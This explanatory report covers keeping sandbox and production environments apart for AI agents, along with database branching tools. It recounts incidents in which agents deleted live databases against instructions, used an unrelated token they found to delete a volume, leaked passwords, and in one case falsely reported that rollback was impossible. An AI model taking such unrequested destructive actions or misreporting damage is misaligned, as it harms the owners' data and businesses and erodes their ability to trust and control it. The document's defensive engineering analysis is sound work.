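# Separating sandbox and production environments for AI agents that act on business data

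## What are sandbox and production environments, and what do AI agents change?

A business that runs its own software usually keeps several copies of it. Customers use one copy, which holds the real orders, accounts and payments. Programmers and testers use the others, where a mistake should do no harm. Each copy, together with its data and passwords, is an environment, and the live one is production. Businesses have long kept the other environments separate from production, and this precaution has a new use now that companies let AI agents work on business records. Such an agent is a language model that operates other programs over many steps. It can correct an address, refund a customer or write to a supplier, and it can make a mistake in any of these tasks.

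A sandbox is a disposable environment where actions have no effect on anything outside it. An agent can try a task there on copied or invented data before anyone lets the same task affect real customers.

### How teams came to keep environments apart

In a typical software team, a change moves through several environments. A programmer writes it on a development machine, and the team tests it, automatically or by hand, in a test environment. It then goes to staging, a longer-lived, shared environment that imitates production, and finally to production. The number of stages, their names and how well they are separated vary between firms. Some staging systems connect to a live database, so an environment's name is weak evidence of what it can reach.

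NIST's *FIPS PUB 73* (1980), a US federal guideline on the security of computer applications, advised against using production data files as test data. It also called for testers to take other important files off-line, or protect them in some other way, in case a test destroyed them or revealed their contents. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Code of practice for information security management* (2000), an international standard that began as a British one, lists "Separation of development and operational facilities" among its controls. The Georgia Technology Authority's *Separate Production and Development Environments* (2008) set a similar rule for the US state's own systems, so that developers would be less likely to change or break a live system by accident.

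The established form of the rule today is control 8.31 of ISO/IEC 27001:2022, the international standard for managing information security. The control reads, "Development, testing and production environments shall be separated and secured" (ISO/IEC, 2022).

That leaves open how much separation is enough. The companion guidance, ISO/IEC 27002:2022, is more specific. The Bureau of Indian Standards republished it unchanged as *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection — Information Security Controls* (2022). An organisation that follows it runs development and production in different domains, for instance on separate virtual machines, and tries out each change in a testing or staging environment before applying it to production. It labels menus so that staff can tell which environment they are in. No single person should be able to change both development and production without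 prior review and approval. A firm may deliberately relax this separation under the guidance, for example by releasing a new version to a few pilot users.

Two of the recommendations conflict. A test environment should match production as closely as possible, or the tests mean little, but it should not contain sensitive information, including personal data. The same conflict arises for anyone who builds a copy of a business for an agent to practise on.

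NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, gives a more useful working definition of "separate". One of its controls, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Separate Test Environments*, requires that activity in the test environment not affect the operational one, and that operational information not pass inadvertently into the test environment. The separation can be physical or logical. Under this definition, a team that tests on a second computer still has to know how that computer can affect the operational one.

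### Agents, tools and an invented refund desk

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in software that gives it tools, memory, permission boundaries and a loop in which to act. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls this software a harness.

The harness sends the model a task and a list of the available tools. The model replies with a request to use one of them, giving the tool's name and the details it needs (its arguments). The harness runs the request, adds the result to the record of the conversation and sends that record back to the model, which makes its next request. This repeats until the model replies that the task is complete. The model can act on databases, bank accounts or anything else outside the conversation only through tools, although a tool that runs any program the model writes can do a great deal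 in one request.

In an invented example, an online retailer of household goods uses an agent to handle customers' refund requests. This refund agent has six tools.

| Tool | What the agent supplies | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|
| Read an order | Order number | Returns the items, price, delivery date and customer details |
| Draft a reply | Text | Saves the text in the support desk's drafts |
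| Edit a customer note | Customer number, new text | Changes the note that staff see beside the customer's name |
| Issue a refund | Order number, amount | Instructs a payment company to return money to the customer's card |
| Send an email | Address, subject, text | Passes the message to an email company for delivery |
| Delete a customer record | Customer number | Removes the customer's entry from the retailer's database |

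If a customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived cracked, the agent might read the order, draft a reply, mention the complaint in the customer note, refund the $60 and email the customer. It might delete a record if another customer asked the retailer to close their account and erase their data.

An agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools over many steps. In this example, the task runs from the complaint about the kettle to the email that closes it. A tool call is one request to a program or service, with its arguments, such as "issue a refund, order 1042, $60". A side effect is any change a call makes beyond returning an answer, such as the $60 leaving the retailer's account. A credential is a key, token or password that lets its holder act on a system, such as the secret key that the payment company requires with each refund request. A credential's scope is the operations,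 resources, environment and time for which it is valid. The retailer's key might allow refunds but no new charges, in the live account only, until the end of the month.

Whether a call is a test depends on the credential it uses and the system that credential opens. The payment company doesn't know what the retailer intended, so if someone at the retailer runs a test with a production key, the payment company's computers will accept the key and move real money.

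### Two meanings of "sandbox"

Engineers use the word "sandbox" for two different protections, and a team can easily buy one while thinking of the other.

Sometimes "sandbox" means an isolated computer, often a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one). The programs an agent writes run there, so a faulty script cannot damage an employee's laptop or read another user's files. In *Sandbox security*, its instructions for this kind of sandbox, OpenAI tells developers to run the work in isolated compute, use separate environments for users who must not share data, and allow outgoing traffic only to approved addresses.

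At other times they mean a copy of the business systems on which the agent acts, such as an order database full of made-up orders or a mail system whose messages reach nobody outside. Researchers build such copies to test agents. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) put agents to work for a simulated day in clones of workplace mail, chat and calendar programs, with other language models playing their coworkers. An agent there can send a disastrous email to a customer without it reaching a real person. "Isolated machine" is a clearer name for the protected computer, and leaves "sandbox" free for the copy of the business systems.

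An isolated machine does not supply that copy. The refund agent could run on one, with no access to any file on the host computer, and still be given the retailer's live payment key so that its refund tool works. When the agent calls the tool, the network rules have to let the request through to the payment company's address because the tool needs it. The payment company checks the key and returns $60 to a real card. The isolation worked as designed by separating the agent's code from the host computer, but it could not prevent the refund because the money was never on the host computer. Under the NIST definition, this is not a separate test environment, since activity inside it changed the retailer's live accounts.

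OpenAI's instructions also assume that code an agent writes can use whatever files, credentials and network access its environment contains. Storing a key in a secrets manager, a locked store for passwords, does not help if the developer then puts the key in the environment, where the agent's code can read it. OpenAI therefore tells developers to give the machine a key that can only connect the environment to OpenAI's service, and warns that the agent's code can read even that one. Keys for other companies' services should stay outside the environment where possible, with a credential broker, a service that attaches them to approved requests on the way out. A broker keeps the agent from seeing the payment key, but if the broker attaches the live key, the payment still goes through and the customer gets $60.

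Conversely, a faithful copy of the retailer's systems on an employee's everyday laptop protects the customers but leaves the laptop, and any live password saved on it, exposed.

### What agents change

The separation rules were developed for people who write programs. The program that passes its tests in staging is usually the same one that later runs in production, and it will mostly do the same thing given the same input, so reviewers can examine a change once, before release. An agent determines much of what it does after release. For each complaint, the refund agent takes a new series of steps on live records that nobody has reviewed beforehand.

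No programmer fixed the order of the steps either. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) note in *Externalization in LLM Agents* that models often work out a long procedure afresh instead of executing it consistently. On Monday the refund agent might read the order before it writes to the customer, and on Tuesday it might promise the refund before it reads the order. An agent can also add steps that nobody wanted. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps an internal log of such incidents. In one, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted remote branches, the shared copies of code that engineers were working on. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. In a third, an agent attempted migrations, which change a database's structure, on a production database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, meaning that the agent took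 initiative the user had not intended. These incidents show that the problem arises in ordinary work, without any attacker, though a few log entries are not enough to estimate a failure rate.

Speed makes such errors harder to stop. Mallett (2026) reported in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* that an AI agent deleted a company database in nine seconds. If the headline of TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* is right, a coding agent erased about 466 files a second. A supervisor who relies on watching the screen has little chance of stepping in at that pace.

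Agents may also use any credential they can reach. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, described a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It read all the variables set on the PC, where programs often keep passwords, and leaked live passwords. Offices rely on most employees leaving a colleague's login alone even when they know it, and this safeguard is weaker with agents. An agent's permissions effectively include those of every key it can read, even keys its developers did not intend it to use. An agent with keys to both development and production has the combination of access that the ISO/IEC guidance denies to a single person without review. NIST made a related point in 1980, that no one individual should be able to trigger a payment without an independent check.

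Advice about labels in menus is less useful for AI agents, because an agent that works through tool calls may never open a menu. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes an agent that mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it.

An agent may also behave differently on a second run. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a small early difference can change the next tool call and everything after it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes consistent outcomes from consistent paths, meaning similar actions in a similar order. Two runs of the refund agent could both issue the correct $60 refund, but one could also rewrite a customer note.

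Barres and colleagues measured how often outcomes differ by giving agents 100 everyday workplace tasks, three times each. The best agent, Astra 6.2 at its highest reasoning effort, succeeded at least once on 84.0% of tasks but all three times on only 50.0%, so it had both passes and failures on 34% of tasks. In one such task, it played a television programming director on a day when a network broadcast displaced an advertiser's show. One run went perfectly, but in the other two the agent offered the advertiser new airtime before the sales manager had approved it. In one of those two, it tried to withdraw the offer after the email had gone out.

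This agent succeeded on 68.2% of single runs. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, it would have passed all three runs on about 32% of tasks, but it did so on 50.0%. Chance therefore does not explain all of the variation. The agent reliably completes some tasks and reliably fails others, with a large uncertain group in between. The percentages probably also understate how well agents do routine office work, since the researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed during development. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) nevertheless reports a similar gap in a different test. An agent built on the older GPT-5 model and operating a computer succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of tasks, but succeeded in all ten on only about 36%.

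When Barres and colleagues raised the reasoning effort, failures to do what the task required fell by 30%, but failures to avoid what it forbade fell by only 10%. The smaller drop is more worrying for a refund desk, because issuing a refund that nobody was owed and sending an email that nobody approved are both failures of the second kind.

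## What went wrong when agents reached live business systems?

Between July 2025 and July 2026, agents doing ordinary programming work destroyed live databases in at least four cases that the people affected described publicly. None involved an attacker. Each agent could delete data that its task did not require it to delete, but each reached that data by a different route.

### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

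Replit sells an agent that writes and runs applications customers describe in ordinary language. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, tried it in July 2025. He told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's article, stored as AI Incident Database's *Report 5578* (2025). He also declared a "code and action freeze", during which nothing in the live system was to change. The agent deleted the live database during the freeze. Fortune reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

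SaaStr found that the agent, which was supposed to be doing development work, had direct access to production data throughout. The German technology news site heise reported in *Artificial intelligence* that Replit used one database for preview, testing and production at the time, which Lemkin had not known. When some queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands on the application's only copy of the data.

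SaaStr counted eleven warnings in capital letters that the agent failed to follow. Those warnings were text in a conversation, and the database would still accept a delete command from the agent. An administrator can also impose a freeze by withdrawing the agent's write permission, and that freeze holds whatever the agent does next.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll back the database. He tried anyway and recovered the data, but lost about 100 hours of working time, according to heise. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's report of the damage. An owner who believes such a report might give up on data that could still be recovered.

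Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded on 20 July. TechTarget reported that his remedies were to separate development and production databases automatically and to fix the agent's lack of access to the right internal documents. Access to those documents might have made the agent less likely to run the command, while a separate database would have limited the damage to test data if the agent ran it anyway. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the first version of the separation, a beta release that gave each application its own development database by default.

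### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering courses. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to move a second website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The press covered the incident in March. His account, alexeyondata's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, is unusually frank about his part in deleting the database.

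The accident turned on Terraform, a program that builds servers, networks and databases from a written description. Terraform keeps a list of what it has built, the state file, and its "destroy" command deletes everything on that list. The steps were these:

1. Grigorev put the new website into the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform, which saved him perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude Code had advised him to keep the two apart.
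2. He had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without the list, Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and started to build them all again. Grigorev noticed and stopped it, but some duplicates already existed.
3. He told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder, including the original state file, to the new computer.
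4. The agent unpacked the folder, and the old list replaced the new one. Grigorev did not notice. The list now named the live course platform.
5. The agent reported that it could not finish the job piece by piece and would run "destroy" instead, because Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them cleanly. That sounded logical to Grigorev, so he let it run.

Before step 4, the same command would have removed only the duplicates, but now it removed the database, the network and the servers behind 2.5 years of homework, projects and leaderboards. Even a reviewer who knew why the agent was using "destroy" would have missed the danger without checking which list was in place.

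The deletion also removed the database's daily snapshots, which Grigorev had not expected. AWS support found one that he could not see from his own account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone contained 1,943,200 rows. Nolan (2026) also reported the recovery in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*. However, OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, states that Grigorev lost the data.

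Grigorev now keeps the state file in shared storage and some of his backups outside Terraform's control. He has switched on deletion protection, and every night an automatic job restores the latest backup and runs a query to check that it works. He no longer lets agents run Terraform. He reviews each plan and types the commands himself, so he does some of the work that the agent was meant to save him.

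### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. It kept its database with Railway, a cloud hosting company. A little over a day after the accident, PocketOS's founder, Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a long account of how the company lost its data. He had been using Cursor, a programming tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

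The agent was working on a routine task in staging when it encountered a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which a database keeps its data. This required a Railway token, and the agent found one that Crane had created to add and remove web domains, in a file unrelated to the task. It sent a deletion request with the token, and the production database was gone in nine seconds. Railway did not require any further confirmation.

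When Crane asked for an explanation, the model wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That explanation is consistent with the events, but the model composed it afterwards, so it is weak evidence of what led to the deletion.

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026, because Crane wrote that Railway had promoted a product on 23 April, the day before the accident. AI Incident Database's *Report 7311* (2026), a stored news article, gives the date as "Friday, April 25", but 25 April 2026 was a Saturday.

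On the Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers reconstruct newer reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

#### Why the backups seemed lost

Crane had newer backups, but they disappeared with the volume. He quoted Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and concluded that they were gone. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gave Railway's explanation that the older API endpoint the agent used had also applied the deletion to the backups, so they looked unavailable on the customer's screen. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer sets up backups.

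Railway recovered the database. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane's message of 27 April announcing the recovery, and describes the recovery as apparently complete. For three days, his business had depended on copies that he could neither see nor restore himself.

#### Who was responsible?

Crane argued that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so that every one of them was in effect a master key. He added that nothing had warned him of this when he created a token for domain changes. Abdelwahab replied that narrower access did exist, and listed four kinds:

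- An account token opens everything in the customer's account, across all its workspaces.
- A workspace token opens a single workspace.
- A project token opens a single project, and the customer can narrow it to one environment.
- OAuth, a method of granting access to another company's application, gives that application only the permissions the user has approved.

Crane's token was the first kind. Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's interface had not made the right choice obvious, and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

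Railway is more convincing than Crane about environments, since a token limited to staging could not have deleted a production volume. But Crane's complaint about operations largely holds. Railway's first three kinds of access determine where the holder can act, and Abdelwahab did not describe any token that could change domains but not delete volumes. If the domains belonged to the live service, a token limited to that project's production environment might still have allowed the deletion.

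Crane also blamed Cursor, whose documentation advertised guardrails that could stop commands from altering or destroying production environments. He had added safety rules of his own, including one that the model quoted back to him. It forbade destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. A request to a hosting company to delete a disk is not a git command, so a literal reader could say that the rule did not apply. Better wording would have closed that gap, but the rule would still have worked only if the model followed it. Crane concluded that such rules are advisory and that enforcement has to be in the tokens and the services that accept them. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

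Railway then added a 48-hour delay to volume deletions requested by a program, which had previously taken effect at once. Deletions through its website already had this delay, which gives customers time to change their minds. Railway now delays deleting the backups too. Crane had noticed the loss and contacted Railway within ten minutes, so under the new rule he could have undone the deletion that afternoon, even if the agent had made the same wrong guess with the same token.

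### The Claude Opus 5 case, July 2026

There is less evidence for the fourth case. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates it to 28 July 2026 and traces it to one Reddit user's account, which the later reports largely repeat. Antipov gives the fullest version.

While reworking the pages of a personal website, the developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database, hosted by Supabase, and let the agent run commands and repair the database's structure without supervision. The agent used Prisma, a tool that changes a database's structure through a series of scripts. To work out what those scripts produce, older versions of Prisma replay them in a second, disposable database called the shadow database. Madden (2026) explained in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that Prisma empties it at the start of every run, without a confirmation prompt.

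The agent ran "prisma migrate diff", a harmless-sounding command that compares two versions of a database's structure. It entered the live database's address as that of the shadow database, and Prisma emptied the live database. The command would have done no harm if the agent had entered the address of a disposable database.

All 22 tables lost their contents, including almost 130 entries about software tools and all users and reviews. Prisma then began rebuilding the tables from outdated scripts that omitted two of them, so those two disappeared entirely. The developer recovered most of the content from backups and other sources and rebuilt the rest. According to Antipov's headline, the agent confused its environments, but it may equally have identified the database correctly without predicting that Prisma would empty it. The reports do not establish which happened. Either way, a read-only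 credential for the live database would have stopped Prisma from emptying it.

Madden, who works for Prisma, argued that most such accidents are failures of tools, not agents. Warnings in older tools named the option that overrides them, and an agent trying to finish its task would use it. In one case Madden cited, an agent dropped 87 tables after a settings file pointed it at production. Prisma's new version has no shadow database and no command to reset a database. Madden was promoting that version, but the argument about warnings is sound, and it also applies to Lemkin's warnings in capital letters. Madden acknowledged that no tool can stop a program that holds the production keys from connecting to the database directly.

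### How often does this happen?

Nobody can calculate an accident rate from these cases, because people chose which incidents to write about and did not report the many tasks that agents completed without harm.

The largest collection of incidents is *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), from the data security company Cyera. Halamish and Tokarev gathered 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, using sources including incident databases, the security press and discussion forums. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort the records, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 verified cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of them, an AI system did harm without any outside attacker.

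Cyera has a commercial interest in the result, since the web page that carries its *Agent-Inflicted Damage* also advertises its products for controlling AI, including Agent Guardian. The figures are also inconsistent. The three categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218, not 344 or 188. Halamish and Tokarev wrote that PocketOS had permanently lost some recent data, though Railway had recovered it a month earlier. They also counted incidents in which robotaxis stopped and stranded their passengers, which have little to do with business records.

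The collection is still useful as a catalogue of what can go wrong. Among the incidents that caused actual damage, the largest group was deletion of data or code, with 65. Lost or wasted money accounted for 19, and 23 were silent failures, such as invented records that nobody noticed at first. A separate category for weak access control contains 59 incidents. In one of them, a user asked Claude Code to close one cryptocurrency position, and the agent moved about 1,446 USDT, a dollar-pegged cryptocurrency, from one of the user's wallets to another. That is closer to processing refunds than a deleted database is. Deleted databases probably dominate the public record partly because their owners notice at once.

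Cyera found only 27 public cases between January and November 2025, then a steep rise from December. Halamish and Tokarev link the rise to the spread of programming agents in companies. More agents would produce more accidents even if each agent became safer, and growing press interest would mean more of those accidents were reported. Reports have continued since. According to *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware), an agent with access to a production server deleted a finished season.

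Cyera's study doesn't include the number of tasks that agents carried out on live systems, so readers can't calculate an accident rate from it. The 188 accidents would amount to one in about 5,300 tasks if agents had completed a million in the period, or one in about 5.3 million if they had completed a billion. The number of accidents is also uncertain, because Halamish and Tokarev believe that most incidents never become public.

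Surveys avoid some of the reporting problem by asking companies directly. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reported one such survey by the analyst firm EMA. The 65% is a share of companies, so a firm whose agent once opened the wrong file counts as much as one whose agents delete records every week. Acting out of scope also may cause no harm.

The cause of even a well-known accident can be disputed. Nolan recounted a Financial Times report that an AWS outage in December 2025 followed changes by Kiro, Amazon's programming agent. Amazon attributed the outage to user error. Both accounts could be true if an engineer gave Kiro too much access. Employees also delete databases, and none of these sources compares agents with employees doing the same work.

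### Which boundaries were missing

The four detailed cases are better evidence of how failures happen than of how often they happen. The table covers five weaknesses: test work that shared data or systems with production, a credential that allowed more than the task needed, deletion that took effect immediately, backups that the same action could delete, and limits that existed only as instructions to the model.

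| Case | Shared data or systems | Over-broad credential | Immediate deletion | Backups within reach | Rules only as instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit and SaaStr | Yes: one database for preview, testing and production | Yes: development work had write access to live data | Yes | No: rollback worked | Yes: the declared freeze |
| DataTalks.Club | Yes: two websites in one Terraform setup | Yes: the agent could delete the whole platform | Yes: no deletion protection | Yes, but AWS could restore a hidden snapshot | Yes: "delete only the duplicates" |
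| PocketOS | Not established | Yes: an account-wide token | Yes, for requests from programs | Yes, but Railway could still recover the data | Yes: Cursor's rules and Crane's own |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes: the live database also served as the disposable one | Yes: unrestricted access to the live database | Yes | Not reported; backups restored part of the data | No rule reported |

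## How is a disposable copy of production built for an agent?

Neither Replit's agent nor the one in the Supabase case had a disposable copy of the database to work on. A full copy of a large database takes time and disk space in proportion to its size, so few teams would make one for every task. Several companies now offer database branches, which are writable copies that share their unchanged data with the source. A team can create one for a single task and delete it an hour later.

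### The life of one sandbox

Suppose that the household-goods retailer wants its refund agent to rehearse on yesterday's complaints before it handles any real ones. The retailer's database holds 500 GB. One rehearsal takes seven steps:

1. The database software takes a snapshot, a record of every table at one moment, such as 2 a.m. Because the moment is the same for every table, orders and payments agree with each other.
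2. A masking program replaces names, addresses, phone numbers and card details with invented ones in a copy of the snapshot.
3. The database software creates a branch of the masked copy for this rehearsal.
4. A script issues a database password that opens only this branch and expires with it. The script also removes any payment keys and live addresses that came along in the copy.
5. The agent works through the complaints, and the harness logs each tool call.
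6. A comparison program lists every row that differs from the masked copy. Order 1042 now has a $60 refund, as it should, but the agent has also rewritten the note of a customer who never complained.
7. The script deletes the branch, its password and any files the agent made. The retailer keeps the log and the list of differences.

Masking personal details before branching saves space and keeps the unmasked records out of the agent's reach. If those details fill a tenth of the database and the retailer masked every branch separately, each branch would store 50 GB of replaced data, for a total of 2 TB across 40 branches. If the retailer masked one parent copy instead, it would store the 50 GB only once.

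The list of differences in step 6 matters because an agent's own account of its work can be wrong, as Lemkin found with Replit's agent.

### How a branch shares data with its source

Storage software divides a database into blocks of, say, 8 KB. A new branch starts as a list of pointers to the source's blocks, so creating it copies almost nothing. When the agent changes an order, the software writes a new version of the block that holds the order and points the branch to it, a method called copy-on-write. The source keeps the old block, and the branch and source still share all the blocks the agent has not changed.

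If the retailer runs 40 rehearsals at once and each changes 0.2% of the 500 GB, each branch adds 1 GB, for a total of about 40 GB, whereas 40 full copies would take 20 TB.

The 0.2% must be a share of the storage, though, not of the records. If an order takes up 200 bytes, an 8 KB block holds about 40 orders, and changing any one of them copies the whole block. An agent that changed 0.2% of the orders, scattered at random, would touch about 7.7% of the blocks. If the whole database looked like this, 40 branches would add about 1.5 TB. That is still far less than 20 TB, but much more than the 40 GB a buyer might have budgeted for.

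Products differ in what they share. Ang, Durand and colleagues (2026), in *BRANCHBENCH*, sorted them by the layer of the database where the sharing takes place:

- Xata and Tiger Data share blocks in the storage system underneath the database. The database software needs no changes, but every new branch needs its own running database server, which takes time to start.
- Neon shares the log, the running record of changes from which a database recovers after a crash. A branch marks a point in the log and continues with a log of its own. Neon may have to replay part of the log to rebuild a page before anyone can read it.
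- Dolt stores data in a tree of small pieces, each with a name computed from its contents. A branch is a pointer to the top of a tree. Dolt can compare two branches quickly, because pieces with the same name are identical, but every read has to work its way down the tree.

In *Zeta-Lite*, Zhang (2026) gives the simplest account of a log-based branch, using a database that runs in a web browser. The branch shows the main database as it stood at the fork, plus any changes made on the branch since.

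Version 18 and later of PostgreSQL, a widely used free database, can also clone a database by sharing blocks if the file system supports it. This requires closing every connection to the source first, so the retailer could not clone its live shop's database without interrupting business. It could clone a restored backup instead.

### Why not use an ordinary transaction?

Databases have long let programs try changes and undo them. A transaction groups changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. A savepoint marks a point inside a transaction that a program can return to. The refund agent could in principle open a transaction in the production database, do its work and then cancel all its changes.

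Rehearsing changes inside a transaction is fine for a few seconds of work in one database, but it causes problems when the work lasts for hours. While the transaction is open, the database has to keep old row versions it would otherwise delete, and other programs must wait to change any row the agent has changed. If the connection drops, the work is lost. The agent also holds a production credential throughout, and a single "commit" command would make its changes permanent in production.

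A transaction also lets the agent pursue only one approach at a time. If the agent returns to a savepoint to try another approach, it loses the database changes it made after that savepoint, so nobody can compare the two results side by side. Cancelling a transaction restores only the rows in that database and does not recall an email, reverse a card refund or restore a file that the agent overwrote.

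The saga, one answer to the decades-old database problem of long transactions, breaks a long job into short transactions and pairs each with an action that offsets it if a later step fails. Ang and colleagues point out that sagas still act on a single shared state. Customers and staff would see each step as it happened, so a saga can repair live work but doesn't provide a separate place to try out changes first.

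### Can branching databases keep up with agents?

An agent that tries many approaches may create hundreds of branches and discard most of them within minutes, whereas human programmers create a few and keep them for days. In April 2026, Ang and colleagues at Columbia University published BranchBench, a benchmark that measures how databases handle this workload. Each test repeatedly creates a branch, changes the data, runs queries to check the result and, in most tests, deletes some or all of the branches.

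They built five workloads on the database of an imaginary wholesale business:

- In software development, five agents add features that change the database's structure.
- In failure reproduction, one agent looks for the past transaction that caused an error. It replays half the history in a branch, checks for the error, and keeps halving the range until it finds the culprit.
- In data cleaning, ten agents try out alternative repairs to faulty records.
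- In tree search, ten agents explore sequences of decisions, such as which warehouse should ship each order, and extend the promising ones.
- In simulation, 1,000 agents each play out one possible future from the same starting point.

The table shows how far each system got within the two-hour limit for each workload. Ang and colleagues tested the PostgreSQL-compatible version of Dolt.

| System | Failure reproduction | Software development | Data cleaning | Tree search | Simulation |
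|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolt | Completed | Completed | Completed | 170 of 1,000 steps | Failed |
| Neon | Completed | 25 of 100 steps | 26 of 200 steps | 33 of 1,000 steps | 348 of 1,000 steps |
| Tiger Data | Completed | Partial | 16 of 200 steps | Partial | Failed |
| PostgreSQL file copy | Completed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Completed |
| PostgreSQL transactions | Completed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Completed |
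| Xata | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

No system completed all five workloads. Xata disabled the researchers' access during the experiments, so its result is weak evidence about its design. Neon's hosted service allowed only 20 live branches at a time, because each one gets its own computer. The PostgreSQL methods could handle only workloads that delete each branch right after checking it.

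Ang and colleagues then compared Neon and Dolt on a smaller version of the workloads that both could finish. Dolt created and switched branches almost instantly, while Neon took 25 times as long to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch to one. But Dolt's reads were 5 to 4,000 times slower than Neon's as branches and changes accumulated. The researchers concluded that current products can offer fast branching or fast data operations, but not both.

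Part of Neon's delay in these ratios was network traffic, because Neon ran as a cloud service and Dolt ran on a server the researchers rented. Dolt's slowest reads were scans across a range of rows while many branches were in use. In a separate test, Dolt looked up single rows faster than Neon, and adding idle branches did not slow the one in use.

A refund rehearsal that looks up one order at a time would avoid the worst of this. It resembles failure reproduction, in which the agent makes a branch, changes it, checks it and deletes it. Every system except Xata completed that workload. The retailer's 40 simultaneous rehearsals would still have exceeded Neon's limit, so the retailer would have had to run them in two batches.

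#### Does Git4Data remove the trade-off?

A newer system did much better on the same benchmark. In *Git4Data*, Gou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added branches to MatrixOne, a database developed by MatrixOrigin, where most of them work. MatrixOne never overwrites stored data. It writes new rows to new files and marks deleted rows separately. A branch is therefore just a new list of existing files, and the software compares two branches by reading only the files added to either since they split.

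Cloning a 100 GB table took 0.2 seconds and 314 KB of storage, while inserting all its rows into a new table took 115 seconds and 34 GB. For step 6 of a rehearsal, the speed of comparing tables matters more. After an update to 1,000 random rows, Git4Data listed the differences in 0.19 seconds, while a handwritten query that read both tables in full took 316 seconds. With a million changed rows, Git4Data took 3.3 seconds and the query took 432. Those times are for tables with a primary key, a column that identifies each row. Without one, Git4Data's comparisons took up to a minute.

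On four of the BranchBench workloads, with about 47 million rows, Git4Data finished 8 to 18 times faster than DoltDB, Dolt's MySQL-compatible version. Gou and colleagues then ran the simulation with 1,000 agents at once. Git4Data finished in 400 seconds, while DoltDB was still running after two hours. With ten times as much data, Git4Data took 600 seconds.

This makes it doubtful that a database has to be slow at either branching or reading. The total times include reads, so reads thousands of times slower than normal would probably have shown up in them. But Gou and colleagues did not test Neon, the system with the fast reads, or report how read times change as branches grow from other branches. The simulation doesn't show this either, because all 1,000 branches start directly from the original database. Their tree search used five agents over 20 steps, while BranchBench's full version uses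 ten agents taking 100 steps each. So Git4Data clearly beats Dolt, but nobody has yet shown that it removes the trade-off.

Gou and colleagues also found that once branching takes almost no resources, shared processors and disks become the new bottleneck. A thousand agents compete for them, and most of the work those agents do is discarded.

### Files and running programs

A consistent copy has to include everything the agent's running session depends on, which is rarely just the database. The agent also writes files, and it may keep a program running for hours with data in memory. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the BranchBench group, describes an agent that explores alternative database structures from a running Python program. If the agent branches only the database, the program still has the old structure in memory. If it branches only the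 program, both copies of the program write to the same database.

Planarian, from September 2026, is the most complete attempt at this so far. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PLANARIAN*, save what they call a statepoint, a version of the files, running programs and remote data that all belong to the same moment. Planarian makes one between tool calls:

1. It waits for any unfinished tool calls, blocks new ones and freezes the programs in the sandbox.
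2. It saves the programs' memory, usually only the parts that have changed since the last statepoint.
3. It takes a copy-on-write snapshot of the files.
4. It notes how many calls the agent has made to outside services.
5. It lets the programs continue.

To return to an earlier state, Planarian stops the programs, undoes later changes to outside data, and restores the files and then the memory. It keeps the agent's conversation and gives the agent a description of the restored state and of what happened last time, so that the agent doesn't assume its old changes still exist or repeat the attempt that failed.

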